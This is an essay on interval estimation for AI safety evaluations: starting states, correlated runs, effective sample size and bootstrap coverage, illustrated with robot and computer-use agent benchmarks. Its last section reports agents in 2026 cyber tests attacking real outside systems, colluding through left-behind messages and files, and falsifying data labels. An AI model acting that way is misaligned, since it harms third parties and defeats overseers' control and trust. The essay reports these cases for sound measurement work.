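*SafeVLA-Bench* shows how much the choice of starting states can matter. In its main results, the policy π0.5 was unsafe in 49 of 200 episodes (24.5%) on LIBERO's spatial tasks. In a later experiment on the same ten tasks with different starting states, it was unsafe in 30 of 200 (15.0%). The later episodes could run for 300 steps instead of 220, but a longer horizon can only raise p(H), so it can't explain the lower rate. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than 2% of such comparisons, so the different starting states are the most likely explanation.

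The starting state does not fully determine the outcome, though. In the same experiment, π0.5 ran eight times from each of 200 other starting states, with new random seeds each time. In one task, 19 of the 20 starting states led to both safe and unsafe successes. In another, three starting states led to unsafe successes but never to a safe one. An evaluator who runs each starting state only once cannot tell whether it leads to both kinds of success or only to unsafe ones, but the overall estimate is still valid.

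### The 17 episodes that began unsafe

Sharing starting states between policies makes comparisons more precise, because a difficult start affects every policy. But a total across policies then contains less information than its size suggests. For example, the 17 episodes that violated a condition at step 0 came from only two starting states. Twelve came from one LIBERO state in which the first recorded frame already had a contact force above 200 newtons. The other five came from a kitchen state, shared by five policies, in which the object to be moved pressed too hard against the furniture.

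Treating the 17 unsafe starts as independent events among 22,500 episodes gives a Wilson interval of 0.05% to 0.12% for their rate. But the benchmark contains only about 2,600 distinct starting states: 800 for LIBERO and 900 for each of two groups of kitchen policies. Counting two unsafe states among 2,600 gives almost the same estimate, 0.08%, but an interval of 0.02% to 0.28%, more than three times as wide.

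These episodes belong in the estimate if their starting states can occur in use. A robot switched on while its gripper is jammed against a shelf is a real hazard, and an evaluator who wants the risk of the whole system should count it. If the force appears only because the simulator placed two objects partly inside each other, the evaluator should exclude that state from the starting distribution, because no real robot will start that way.

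An evaluator who excludes such states should write the rule before the test, apply it to the starting state before the policy acts, and draw a replacement for each rejected state. If r is the proportion of starts that the rule rejects as unsafe and p′ is the risk from the accepted ones, the risk including both is

p = r + (1 − r)p′.

Reporting r beside p′ lets a reader recover either quantity.

The rule should be based on the state itself, not the first frame of each policy's recording. Eighteen policies ran the LIBERO suite with the bad state, but only 12 recorded a violation at step 0, so a rule based on the recordings would remove the state for some policies and keep it for others. *SafeVLA-Bench* keeps all 17 episodes in its results and discloses them, which is reasonable because they change any policy's unsafe rate in a suite by at most half a percentage point.

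### CORE-RL: a new start for every episode

GS and colleagues test four policies on each of three simulated robots: an ant-like walker with a speed limit, a car, and a simple point robot that has to reach a goal. They train each policy once, freeze it, and run 10,000 episodes in every test condition, each from a new random start. A policy passes if the upper Clopper–Pearson limit on its failure rate is at most 5%.

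A missed goal counts as a failure, as does a total safety cost above the budget, here 100. The safest training method, TRPO-Lagrangian, penalises safety costs during training and gave these results without added noise:

| Robot | Over the safety budget (upper limit) | Any failure (upper limit) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.00% (0.04%) | 0.81% (1.04%) | Pass |
| Car | 3.00% (3.41%) | 4.60% (5.10%) | Fail |
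| Point | 2.09% (2.44%) | 2.87% (3.28%) | Pass |

The other nine policies failed. If only the safety budget counted, five of the 12 policies, including the car policy in the table, would pass instead of two.

The car policy did not pass, although its observed failure rate was below 5%, because the certificate had to cover several noise conditions at once. GS and colleagues tested each policy at nine combinations of sensor and actuator noise and wanted 90% confidence in all nine upper limits together, so they used the Bonferroni method, which raises each limit. For a single condition at 90% confidence, the upper limit for 460 failures in 10,000 would be about 4.9%, and the policy would pass.

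Their results also allow a check on independence. For the ant, they list two results for each policy without noise, apparently from separate batches of 10,000 episodes. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed 81 times in one batch and 76 times in the other. If the episodes are independent, the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 12.5, so a difference of five is not surprising. The differences for the other three policies are also within one standard deviation. This check would not detect a weak dependence, but if hidden conditions had changed a lot between the batches, the counts would probably have differed by more.

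GS and colleagues trained each policy with a single random seed, so the results apply to those 12 policies and not to the training methods. Another training run could produce a policy with a different risk, and running more episodes of the first policy would not reveal that difference.

### A procedure for independent episodes

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) advises evaluators to write a test plan before the first episode, stating how they will choose starting states and how many episodes they will run. The paper is about robots that learn from human demonstrations, but the advice applies to any policy. The following procedure draws on this advice and the two evaluations above.

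1. Write down the unsafe event, the horizon, the starting distribution, the number of episodes n, and the rules for rejected starts and crashes. GS and colleagues calculate that certifying a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 episodes if none fail, 306 if ten fail and 1,202 if fifty fail. Choose n from the failure rate you expect, and keep to it.

2. Draw the starting state of each episode independently from the stated distribution. If the intended use is a mixture of tasks, draw the task too, or fix the number of episodes per task and make the claim about that mixture.

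3. Give the environment and the policy separate random seeds, and use new ones for every episode. A policy that starts every episode with the same seed meets each new scene with the same sequence of random choices, so one unlucky sequence affects the whole batch. Separate seeds also help in comparisons. If the environment and the policy share one stream of random numbers, a policy that uses more of them changes the noise in the environment, and two policies no longer face the same conditions.

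4. Reset everything that can carry information into the next episode, including the simulator, the robot's controllers and the policy's memory. π0.5, for example, plans ten actions at a time. If the software does not empty the queue, the next episode can begin with actions meant for the last one.

5. Run all n episodes and log every one, with its starting state, its seeds, the step of the first unsafe event and the reason it ended. Recording the forces and positions at each step as well lets the evaluator apply a new safety condition later. *SafeVLA-Bench* re-scored 600 stored episodes with an added condition in 1.3 seconds, without running the robot again.

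On a physical robot, the second and fourth steps are the hardest. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues give the example of lighting that changes between episodes as the sun sets. Suppose the risk rises from 10% in the afternoon to 30% in the evening. The episodes may still be independent given the time of day, but they are not identically distributed, and the count estimates only the average risk over that session. An evaluator can keep the lighting constant to estimate the risk under that lighting, or draw the time of day at random as part of the starting state to estimate the average risk across times of day.

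They also checked their method in simulation, where they could estimate the true success rate from 1,000 further episodes. For each of five tasks, they computed 100 lower limits at 95% confidence, each from 40 episodes. The limits were below the true rate in 474 of 500 cases, or 94.8%.

Their limit is a modified Clopper–Pearson limit. It adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count before computing the limit, which removes the excess coverage caused by whole-number counts. Coverage is exactly 95%, and the limit is as tight as possible, but two evaluators with the same data get different answers. For 4 successes in 50, the lower limit can lie anywhere between 2.8%, the ordinary Clopper–Pearson value, and 4.0%. The ordinary limit is easier to defend in a contract or regulation.

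### Simulated risk and real risk

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, assume that successive simulated runs are independent and identically distributed, and that the simulator exactly matches the random behaviour the robot will meet in use. Under these assumptions, their upper limit on the probability of failure is equivalent to a one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit.

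The procedure above can secure the first assumption, but no number of simulated episodes can test the second. If the probability of any event differs by at most ε between simulated and real episodes, the real risk is at most the simulated upper limit plus ε. After 10,000 simulated episodes with no unsafe event, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.03% for the simulated risk, but if ε is one percentage point, the limit for the real risk is 1.03%. Nearly all of that comes from ε, which more simulation does not reduce.

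The gap can be large even when the simulator seems close to reality. When GS and colleagues added moderate random noise to the point robot's observations, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's failure rate rose from 2.9% to 38.9%. Twice as much noise on its actions left the rate at 3.0%. An evaluator whose simulator has perfect sensors would therefore badly underestimate the risk of a robot with poor ones.

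It is also hard to guess which differences matter. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues changed the colours in five simulated tasks after training the policies. A lime-green can on a beige floor greatly reduced success in one task, as did a tan square in another, but a blue cube made little difference in a third.

Contact forces are a particular problem for safety estimates. MuJoCo, the physics engine behind *SafeVLA-Bench*, resolves contact once per step, so it smooths out brief impacts, and the size of a force peak is partly an artefact. On LIBERO, a typical force violation lasts a single control step, or 50 milliseconds. Counting only forces that exceed the limit for two steps in a row lowers the unsafe rates of the 15 most successful policies from 18–28% to 10–22%. Only measurements on a real arm could show which range is more accurate.

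The benchmark includes a small test on real hardware, with 40 episodes of one policy on a low-cost arm. In four of them (10%, Wilson interval 4.0% to 23.1%), the robot completed the task unsafely because the object slipped or fell before the intended release. The arm had no force sensors, so one of the researchers judged each episode from video, and only two of the eight conditions could be scored. The result confirms that unsafe successes happen outside the simulator, but it can't be used to check the accuracy of the simulated rates, because the tasks and the unsafe event were different.

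Episodes on a physical robot also have a starting distribution, and a success rate estimated under one distribution may not predict the rate under another. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues trained a robot to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, then tested it 50 times in each of two new settings. With other objects on the table but none of them red, it succeeded 38 times, and their 95% lower limit on the success rate was 64.1%. With a second red object in view, it succeeded four times.

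A modest number of real episodes can reveal a large error in the simulator. If 40 real episodes are all safe, the exact 95% upper limit on the real risk is 7.2%, which is far too high to confirm a simulated risk of 0.03%. But if the real risk were 20%, the chance of 40 safe episodes would be about 1 in 7,500.

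## Computer-use agents: repeated runs on shared tasks

A robot simulator can draw a new starting state for every episode with almost no extra work. New tasks take more work to create for computer-use agents, which are programs that operate a phone or desktop through screenshots, taps and keystrokes. Each task needs a working application, an instruction and a reliable check of the result, so evaluators tend to run a limited set of tasks several times each. Runs of the same task often end the same way, so a binomial interval that treats every run as independent can be far too narrow.

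In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta measure how much too narrow these intervals are. They count successful runs, but the same statistics apply to unsafe runs because both are yes-or-no outcomes.

### Apps, scenarios, configurations and runs

The DigiWorld benchmark has 15 Android apps built for it, including email, banking and food delivery. Each app has a set of scenarios, which are task templates such as "send this amount to this person", and there are 387 scenarios in all. To turn a scenario into a configuration, the evaluator fills in the template and chooses a database of contacts and records, a visual theme and a starting screen. More than 3.2 million configurations are possible. The agent can run several times in one configuration, and those runs differ only in the agent's random choices.

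Runs can resemble each other at every level. Runs in one configuration start from the same screen, configurations of one scenario need similar steps, and scenarios in one app share menus and buttons. Details that look harmless also affect the outcome. When only the theme changed, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate moved by 16 percentage points on average, though part of that is chance because each rate comes from few runs.

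D'Oro and colleagues compute a single score by averaging the results within each app and then averaging across the 15 apps. The food-delivery app, with 14 scenarios, therefore counts as much as the online shop, with 58. An evaluator of unsafe events should instead weight each app by how often people will use the agent in it, because p(H) depends on the mix of apps in use.

### Wilson intervals from three runs

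For a single configuration, D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval and claim that its coverage is close to 95% even with three runs. With so few runs there are only four possible intervals, so we can check this claim by hand:

| Unsafe runs out of 3 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 56.1% |
| 1 | 6.1% to 79.2% |
| 2 | 20.8% to 93.9% |
| 3 | 43.9% to 100% |

The lower limit after one unsafe run is 6.149%. If the true risk is just below this limit, the interval contains it only when all three runs are safe, so coverage is 0.9385³, or 82.7%. Brown and colleagues found the same kind of dip in large batches, where coverage fell to 84%. If the true risk is just above the limit, the interval after one unsafe run also contains it, and coverage rises to 98.9%.

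The 95% figure is an average over many configurations. In the evaluation data, about 68% of configurations had a success rate of 0% and 32% had a rate of 100%. For each configuration, D'Oro and colleagues drew a plausible true probability from the Jeffreys posterior, simulated new runs and checked whether the interval contained that probability. After three failures, for example, they drew from a Beta(0.5, 3.5) distribution. Averaging the exact coverage over that distribution gives about 95%, so their simulated average is right, but it doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for a configuration whose risk is 6%.

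The Wald interval did much worse in the same test, with 25% coverage, because it has zero width when all three results are identical. But the Wilson interval still extends to 56% after three safe runs, so an evaluator has to combine many configurations to learn anything useful, and then has to account for the similarity between runs.

### Coverage of 17%, 56% and 95%

D'Oro and colleagues tested ways of combining the runs on simulated benchmarks with known success probabilities. Each benchmark had 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three runs per configuration, for 9,720 runs. The apps' success rates came from a real model's results and ranged from 16% to 62%. Success rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across scenarios within an app and 5 points across configurations within a scenario.

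They computed the intervals with a bootstrap. A bootstrap draws new data sets from the observed results, with replacement, and recalculates the score for each. The middle 95% of those scores is the interval. Its width depends on what the evaluator redraws:

| What the bootstrap redraws | Coverage of the true score |
|---|---|
| Runs | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

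Redrawing only the runs assumes that the agent's random choices are the only source of uncertainty. In the simulation, the selection of scenarios mattered more. A benchmark that happened to contain many easy scenarios gave a high score no matter how many times the agent ran them, and the 17% interval did not account for this.

### Why 1,000 runs can be worth 182

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes from the same group, here two runs of the same task. Suppose task i has risk p_i and the average risk over tasks is p. Given the task, its runs are independent. Across tasks they are correlated, because two runs of a dangerous task are both likely to be unsafe. Their covariance is the variance of p_i, so

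ρ = Var(p_i) / [p(1 − p)].

If every task has the same risk, ρ is 0. If every task is either always safe or always unsafe, ρ is 1.

Now take a group of m runs and add up their scores. The variance of the sum has m terms of p(1 − p), one for each run, and m(m − 1) covariance terms of ρp(1 − p), one for each ordered pair. The total is m p(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With n episodes in independent groups of m, the variance of the overall unsafe rate is therefore

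[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in the second bracket is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent episodes that would give the same precision.

Suppose an evaluator draws 100 tasks at random, runs each ten times and finds 86 unsafe runs in 1,000. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the effective sample size is 1,000/5.5, or about 182. Replacing 1,000 with 182 in the Wilson formula widens the interval from 7.0%–10.5% to 5.3%–13.6%. Intervals computed with 1,000 would contain the true risk only about 60% of the time.

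A modest difference between tasks is enough to produce a correlation of 0.5. This correlation arises, for example, if 16% of tasks are unsafe in 54% of their runs and the rest are always safe.

With ρ = 0.5, extra runs of the same tasks soon stop helping:

| Tasks | Runs of each | Episodes | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 |
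| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 667 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The effective sample size never exceeds 100/ρ, or 200, no matter how many times the agent repeats the 100 tasks. Doubling the number of tasks doubles that limit.

These figures apply to claims about new tasks from the same source. If the agent will only ever do these 100 tasks, the differences between them add no uncertainty, just as with a fixed list of robot starts. The variance is then p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/n, and the interval extends about 1.2 points on each side of the estimate, compared with about 4.1 points for new tasks. The ordinary binomial interval extends 1.7 points, which is too wide for the fixed tasks and too narrow for new ones.

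The same arithmetic explains the simulated benchmarks. A standard deviation of 25 points between scenarios, around an average success rate of 41%, gives ρ of about 0.26. Each scenario had 81 runs, so the design effect was about 22 and the 9,720 runs were equivalent to about 450 independent ones. An ordinary binomial interval on all the runs would contain the true score only about a third of the time. An interval from resampling runs does even worse, partly because resampling just three runs per configuration understates the variance among them by a third.

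### A script that repeats itself

A replay script is the extreme case. D'Oro and colleagues recorded the taps and keystrokes from a frontier model's successful runs in a script of about one megabyte, which repeats them regardless of what is on the screen. If the environment is deterministic and always starts in the same state, the script gets the same result every time, so ρ is 1 and ten runs of a task give no more information than one.

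| Benchmark | Frontier model | Replay script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

OSWorld and MobileWorld start each task from one fixed state, so a script can replay the actions recorded from a model's successful run. The script can succeed more often than the model because it needs only one recorded success per task. D'Oro and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, the script's expected success rate equals the model's pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. DigiWorld changes the configuration, so the recorded taps land on the wrong buttons.

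An evaluator might also report the proportion of tasks with at least one unsafe run in ten. This proportion does not estimate p(H), and it depends heavily on ρ even when the average risk per run is the same. With an average risk of 8.6% per run, the proportion would be 59% if every task had the same risk, but it is 16% if 16% of tasks carry all the risk, as in the example with ρ = 0.5.

### One hidden cause for the whole batch

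Correlation reduces the effective sample size the most when all the episodes form one group (m = n). The effective sample size is then n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], which never exceeds 1/ρ.

Suppose a permission dialog has two versions, and the evaluator's test phone has one of them for the whole batch. The agent's risk is 4% with one version and 14% with the other. Half of users have each version, so the average risk in use is 9%. The intraclass correlation is only 0.03, but the effective sample size can't rise above 33. The Wilson interval is 3.0% to 5.4% if 40 of 1,000 episodes are unsafe, and 12.0% to 16.3% if 140 are. Both intervals exclude 9%, and running more episodes on the same phone would only make them narrower.

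The intervals are valid for the risk with the version the evaluator happened to use, but applying them to all users is a mistake. The evaluator can't detect this mistake from the batch alone, because within the batch the episodes behave exactly like independent coin flips. To estimate this kind of correlation, the evaluator needs several batches, with the shared condition redrawn for each.

D'Oro and colleagues found a shared cause of failure in MobileWorld when they tested the replay script. Eight shopping tasks failed in every run of every model with the same error message, which they attribute to a broken callback in the app. They excluded those tasks. If the unsafe event had been an unauthorised purchase that the evaluator detected through the same callback, the agents might have looked safe, and more runs would not have revealed the problem.

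### Environments that carry over from one run to the next

The outcome of a run can also depend on earlier runs. If an agent leaves a confirmation setting off and nobody resets the phone, the next run is more dangerous. Miao and Gastwirth (2004) study this problem in *The effect of dependence on confidence intervals for a population proportion*. *Confidence Limits for Digital Error Rates from Dependent Transmissions* (Crow and Miles, 1977) gives formulas that an evaluator can use directly.

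Crow and Miles studied digital communication, where errors come in bursts. They add one quantity to the binomial model: λ, the probability of an error immediately after another error. The correlation between neighbouring transmissions is then

r = (λ − p)/(1 − p).

It is positive if errors cluster and negative if they tend to alternate with correct transmissions. In this model, the correlation between transmissions j steps apart is r^j. Adding up the correlations on both sides of a transmission shows that, in a long sequence, dependence multiplies the variance by

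1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

In their telephone data, 38 of the first 20,000 transmissions (0.19%) were errors, but the estimate of λ was 34%. These figures give r = 0.34 and a variance about twice the binomial one, so the 20,000 transmissions estimate the error rate about as precisely as 9,800 independent ones would.

For 86 unsafe runs in 1,000 with r = 0.5, the factor is 3, the effective sample size is 333 and the Wilson interval is 6.0% to 12.1%. This is narrower than the interval for tasks run ten times with ρ = 0.5, because serial correlation in this model fades as runs get further apart, while the first and tenth runs of a shared task are as strongly correlated as the first and second. More runs therefore keep adding information at a steady rate, unless the leftover condition never clears, as when the first run makes a permanent change that becomes a hidden cause for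 all the others.

The formula assumes that p and λ stay constant, and Crow and Miles describe tests for sudden changes in them. If no error occurs, λ can't be estimated, and the upper limit is indeterminate.

Earlier runs can also change the risk itself, which a wider interval does not correct. If an agent deletes the only customer database in its third run, it cannot delete that database in the next 997. The count would be 1 in 1,000 even if the risk from a fresh start were 30%. Resetting the environment before every run solves both problems. DigiWorld does this by loading the chosen database and screen state, so the effects of one run do not carry over to the next.

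### One run for each independently drawn task

If the evaluator draws a new task for every episode and runs it once, the episodes are independent and the number of unsafe episodes is binomial, however much the tasks differ. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier et al., 2026) describes this design for predicting the outcome of a single future episode. The evaluator needs a source that can supply tasks independently and in the proportions expected in use. When ρ is positive, this design also gives the most precise estimate of the average risk for a fixed number of episodes, because the design effect is smallest at m = 1.

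Schnitzer and colleagues call the design sample-inefficient because it uses only one run of each task. If writing a task takes far more work than running it, an evaluator may reasonably run each task a few times. A program like DigiWorld's can generate new configurations with little effort, but a thousand configurations from 15 apps still provide little evidence about a sixteenth app.

The design also gives a conservative upper limit when repeated runs produce no unsafe event. Suppose all 1,000 runs across 100 randomly drawn tasks are safe. If the runs were independent, the one-sided 95% upper limit would be 0.30%. Without any assumption about ρ, the evaluator can count only one run per task, which gives a limit of 2.95%. The other 900 runs can't lower this limit, because if 2.95% of tasks were always unsafe and the rest always safe, a random draw of 100 tasks would miss every unsafe one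 5% of the time, however often the agent repeated them.

### Effective sample size in the Wilson formula

When the evaluator has already run the same tasks repeatedly, the differences between tasks supply an estimate of the effective sample size. Let g be the number of tasks, p̂_i the unsafe rate on task i and p̂ the overall rate. If each task has the same number of runs, the estimated variance of p̂ is

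V = Σ(p̂_i − p̂)² / [g(g − 1)],

and the effective sample size is p̂(1 − p̂)/V. The evaluator puts this number in place of n in the Wilson formula and keeps p̂ as it is.

For example, suppose each of 100 tasks is run ten times, and 84 tasks have no unsafe runs. Of the other 16, 2 tasks have 3 unsafe runs, 3 have 4, 4 have 5, 3 have 6, 2 have 7 and 2 have 8. That makes 86 unsafe runs. The formula gives a standard error of 2.07 percentage points and an effective sample size of 183, so the interval is again about 5.3% to 13.6%. The calculation makes no assumption about what happens within a task, but it requires the tasks to be independent.

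The estimate of V is uncertain. *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) tested this approach for household surveys, where people from the same cluster tend to give similar answers. The study simulated 648 combinations of sample size, cluster size, correlation and other settings, with 10,000 samples for each. Under clustering, every interval they tried fell short of its stated coverage when they estimated V in the simple way. They attribute the shortfall of the better intervals, including Wilson, mainly to errors in the estimated effective sample size.

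Their best remedy was to assume the same correlation within every cluster and estimate it from all the data. They consider this assumption unrealistically simple, but it made the estimate less variable, which more than compensated for possible bias. They recommend using this estimate with the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. They also tested a simpler correction that multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution. Without strata, the degrees of freedom are the number of clusters minus one. For 100 tasks, this correction lowers the effective sample size from 182 to about 177, but for ten tasks it lowers it by a quarter.

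Franco and colleagues left out samples whose estimated variance was zero, so their coverage figures don't apply to a batch with no unsafe runs. For such a batch, V is zero and the formula fails, but the one-run-per-task limit still works.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

The method with 95% coverage in the Meta simulation is a hierarchical bootstrap. Within each app, it resamples the scenarios, then the settings that make up each configuration, then the runs. It can handle unequal numbers of runs and scores more complicated than a proportion. It doesn't resample the apps, because D'Oro and colleagues treat them as a chosen set. The interval therefore describes new scenarios in those 15 apps and would be too narrow for a claim about apps in general.

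The 95% coverage depends on the simulation's settings. In a further test where scenarios and configurations did not differ in difficulty within an app, the full bootstrap's intervals were 6.1 points wide and contained the true score every time. Redrawing only runs gave intervals 1.3 points wide and 86% coverage, so intervals of about 1.7 points would have been enough for 95%. The full bootstrap's intervals are too wide there because it counts some of the randomness more than once. A scenario's observed rate already includes the chance variation in its runs, and redrawing those runs adds that variation again. Redrawing whole scenarios with all their results avoids this, but it somewhat understates the variance when an app has few scenarios.

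More seriously for safety evaluation, a bootstrap resamples only the observed runs. If a batch has no unsafe runs, every resample also has none, so the interval is 0% to 0%. The Wald interval has the same flaw, which makes it useless for such batches.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, found the same weakness when estimating error rates for programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Each photograph appears in many comparisons, so the errors are correlated. In simulations with 50 people and five images of each, every bootstrap they tried had poor coverage when the rate of wrongly rejected matches was close to zero. The ordinary Wilson interval was too narrow when that rate was high. Only a Wilson interval with a variance adjusted for the dependence had accurate coverage throughout. The adjusted Wilson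 interval is therefore a better choice than a bootstrap when an evaluator expects few unsafe events.

### A two-level bound for individual tasks

The average risk across tasks can be low even when a few tasks are dangerous. A company that uses an agent for one payroll procedure every day cares about the risk on that procedure, not the average over everything the agent can do. Schnitzer and colleagues address this by bounding the proportion of tasks that meet a stated standard.

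The evaluator draws N tasks independently, runs each one many times and computes a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on each task's risk. Each limit has a small probability β of being too low. The theorem then combines two uncertainties: some of those limits may be wrong, and the sampled tasks may be safer than the rest. In the simplest case, every task's limit meets the standard. If the calculation allows up to j of the limits to be wrong, the proportion ε of all tasks that may fail the standard is the solution of

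P(Bin(N, ε) ≤ j) = δ/(N + 1) − P(Bin(N, β) > j),

where Bin(N, ε) is a binomial count and 1 − δ is the overall confidence. The evaluator tries each j and keeps the smallest ε. Dividing δ by N + 1 pays for that search. The standard itself must be fixed in advance.

In one experiment, Schnitzer and colleagues used 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each, with β = 0.01% and 99% confidence. If all 200,000 runs were safe, each task's limit would be 0.92%. The smallest usable j is 2, which gives an ε of about 7%, so the evaluator could claim with 99% confidence that at least about 93% of all tasks have a risk below 0.92%. With ten safe runs per task, each task's limit would be 60%, so the method needs many runs of each task as well as many tasks.

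Their experiments covered a grid world, two simulated walking robots and a navigation task with written rules. In each environment, the guaranteed proportion was below the proportion they estimated from ten million further episodes.

The bound is a poor way to estimate p(H) because the remaining 7% of tasks could be unsafe on every run, so the average risk could be as high as about 8%. One safe run on each of the same 200 tasks gives a limit of 2.3% at the same confidence, with a thousandth of the runs.

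## Cyber tests of AI agents in 2026: counting runs, events and models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gives agents hacking challenges on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In July 2026 it tested seven models on two ranges, in a total of 122 runs. To measure the most the models could do, it left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions and finds no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

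An evaluator could divide either 10 or 19 by 122, and could pool all seven models or estimate each one separately. These choices change the estimate more than the choice of interval does.

### Ten runs, nineteen actions

Each run counts once, however many actions it contains, so the count for p(H) is 10. The estimate is 10/122, or 8.2%, with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%.

Putting 19 into the same formula would give 15.6%, with an interval of 10.2% to 23.0%. That figure isn't a probability, because 130 actions would give a result above 100%. The actions also came in clusters. According to a summary in Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), a single run of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 contained seven of them.

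The average number of actions per run, 0.156, is a valid measure of how much unsanctioned activity occurred, but its standard error must be calculated from the variation between runs. One run had seven actions, another had two, and the other eight runs with any actions had ten in total, which gives a standard error of about 0.07. Treating the 19 actions as independent would give about 0.04.

"Incident" is an even less precise unit, because one incident can cover several runs. Anthropic reports four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during other cyber tests. Three were single runs, but the fourth was four runs of the same test that all attacked the same target. The count for p(H) is therefore seven runs. Four of them share a task, so they provide less information than four independent runs would.

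### One interval for seven models

AISI did 43 runs of Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, both in one run. Mythos 5 took the other 17, so the other nine runs with such actions were all of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (20.9%) | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 0.5% to 14.5% |
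| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The pooled interval contains none of the three observed rates above it. It describes the average risk over these 122 runs, which depends on how AISI divided the runs among the models. Mythos 5 had 35% of them. If AISI had run each model equally often and each had kept its observed rate, the overall rate would have been about 3.4%.

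If the runs are independent, pooling models with different risks does not make the interval too narrow. As with a fixed list of robot starts, differences in risk between runs reduce the variance of the count below the binomial value by Σ(p_i − p̄)², where p_i is the risk of run i and p̄ is the average risk. With the observed rates in place of the true risks, the variance falls from 9.18 to 8.09 and the standard deviation from 3.03 to 2.84. The interval of 4.5% to 14.4% is therefore slightly too wide for the average risk over these runs, but it does not bound the risk of any one model.

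OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave two models a simulated research task. GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Pooling the runs gives 53 in 10,100, with an interval of 0.4% to 0.7%, but the separate intervals are 0.11% to 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% to 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

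The five models without an unsanctioned action had 44 runs in total, which limits the average risk over those runs to about 8%. But at least one of the five had eight runs or fewer, and eight clean runs alone allow a risk of up to 32%.

### What one agent left for another

AISI's runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) confirms that GPT-5.6 Sol reused something another company's agent had left in public. GPT-5.6 Sol's count of 1 in 35 may therefore depend on which other models AISI was testing that week. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

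Runs can also be correlated because they share a mistake in the set-up. In some of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, although some agents broke them even with correct instructions.

If one agent's actions make another's more likely, the variance of the count increases, which can easily outweigh the small reduction from pooling. The 122 runs would then carry less information than 122 independent ones, and the interval would be too narrow. The correlation formula for shared tasks could give the size of the effect, but only with several batches isolated from each other. AISI also ended all the runs once its security team raised the alarm, and stopping a test because of its results causes a separate statistical problem.

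For these reasons, the table's intervals are best read as the minimum uncertainty given the counts. The results are moderately strong evidence that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in risk. If the two had the same risk and all runs were independent, a split at least as uneven as 9 in 43 against 1 in 35 would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

### Percentages without a denominator

After the July incident, AISI built a test in which other language models simulated everything the agent could contact. The agent received a difficult security challenge with internet access that seemed to be on by accident. The unsafe event was an attack on software outside the challenge.

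According to the system card, GPT-6 Astra showed the unsafe behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12.0% (9.5% to 15.2%), when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500, or 0.4% (0.1% to 1.4%), when they ruled out its use more explicitly. The model's weights were the same, but the prompt is part of the frozen policy, so the two rates estimate different risks.

The press reported AISI's later results as percentages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. It does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot compute an interval.

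The smallest equal number of runs that fits both nonzero percentages is 48, with 14 and 3 attacks. But 140 and 30 attacks in 480 runs fit just as well:

| Model | Reported rate | Interval if n = 48 | Interval if n = 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 18.2% to 43.2% | 25.3% to 33.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 2.1% to 16.8% | 4.4% to 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% to 7.4% | 0% to 0.8% |

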